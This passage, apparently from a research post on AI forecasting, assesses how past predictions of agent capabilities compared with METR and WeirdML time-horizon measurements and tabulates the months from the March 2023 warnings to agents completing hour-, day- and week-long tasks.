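These forecasts are also not a fair sample of what people expected. People remember predictions that were bold, famous for their source or strikingly right, and nobody kept a record of the users who expected AutoGPT to be running their business by summer. Ngo acknowledged a version of this problem. The scale was two years old when Ngo published it, and Ngo would not have shared it after a change of mind. Less famous forecasts from the past year also predicted slower progress than occurred. In February 2026 an analyst's Twitter followers guessed an average time horizon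 of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR later estimated 12. A forum commenter extended the trend from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and predicted an eight-hour horizon in September 2026, seven months later than it happened.

A loosely worded forecast can be judged either right or wrong. Someone has to decide what "a couple of years", "whole apps" and "far from reliable" mean, and that person usually already knows what happened. One of Ngo's readers tried to fix this at the time by turning the list into public prediction markets, which require someone to write down what would count. Several forecasters have since judged their own forecasts, and their judgments are more credible because they have something to lose. In November, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than Davidson had realised, and improving faster.

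### Months from the warnings to working agents

The same measurements give the number of months between the warnings and the arrival of agents that could finish tasks of a given length. The pause letter and OpenAI's system card both appeared in March 2023.

| Task length | 50% success, METR's tasks | 50% success, WeirdML | 80% success, METR's tasks (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 23 months (February 2025) | 12 months (March 2024) | 32 to 35 months |
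| One working day (8 hours) | 35 months (February 2026) | 25 months (April 2025) | about 42 months |
| One working week (40 hours) | 42 months (September 2026) | just short after 35 months (February 2026) | 49 to 51 months, if growth continues |

Measured from the October 2023 paper by Bengio and colleagues, every figure is seven months shorter.

These dates are approximate. In its January test, METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106, so agents may have reached an hour a few months earlier or later. In March, METR (2026) found that using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would bring Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.8, just under a working day. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were off by a factor of 2.3, a possibility ErnestScribbler considered, each date would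 move by about five months at recent rates.

The choice of tasks matters more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and found a similar doubling time, 4.8 months, but much longer horizons. GPT-4's horizon was 24 minutes, compared with about four on METR's tasks. Agents therefore reached a one-hour horizon 11 months earlier than on METR's tasks, and a horizon of a working day ten months earlier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about two hours short of a full week.

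The dates are later if the bar is 80% success. At METR's usual ratio, the 80% horizon is 2 to 2.6 doublings behind the 50% one, or roughly eight to ten months at one doubling every four months. By this estimate, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 was the first model to complete hour-long tasks 80% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra can do the same for tasks of about a working day. No model has yet reached a week. METR's curve may underestimate 80% horizons, since the alternatives METR tried raised them by up to 100%, which would make these dates up to about four months earlier.

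The lead time is much longer when measured on real work. A curve fitted to OpenAI's internal success rates reaches one-hour tasks at 50% success in about spring 2026, some 37 months after the first warnings. At 80% success, the task length was still far below an hour in October 2026, 43 months after those warnings.
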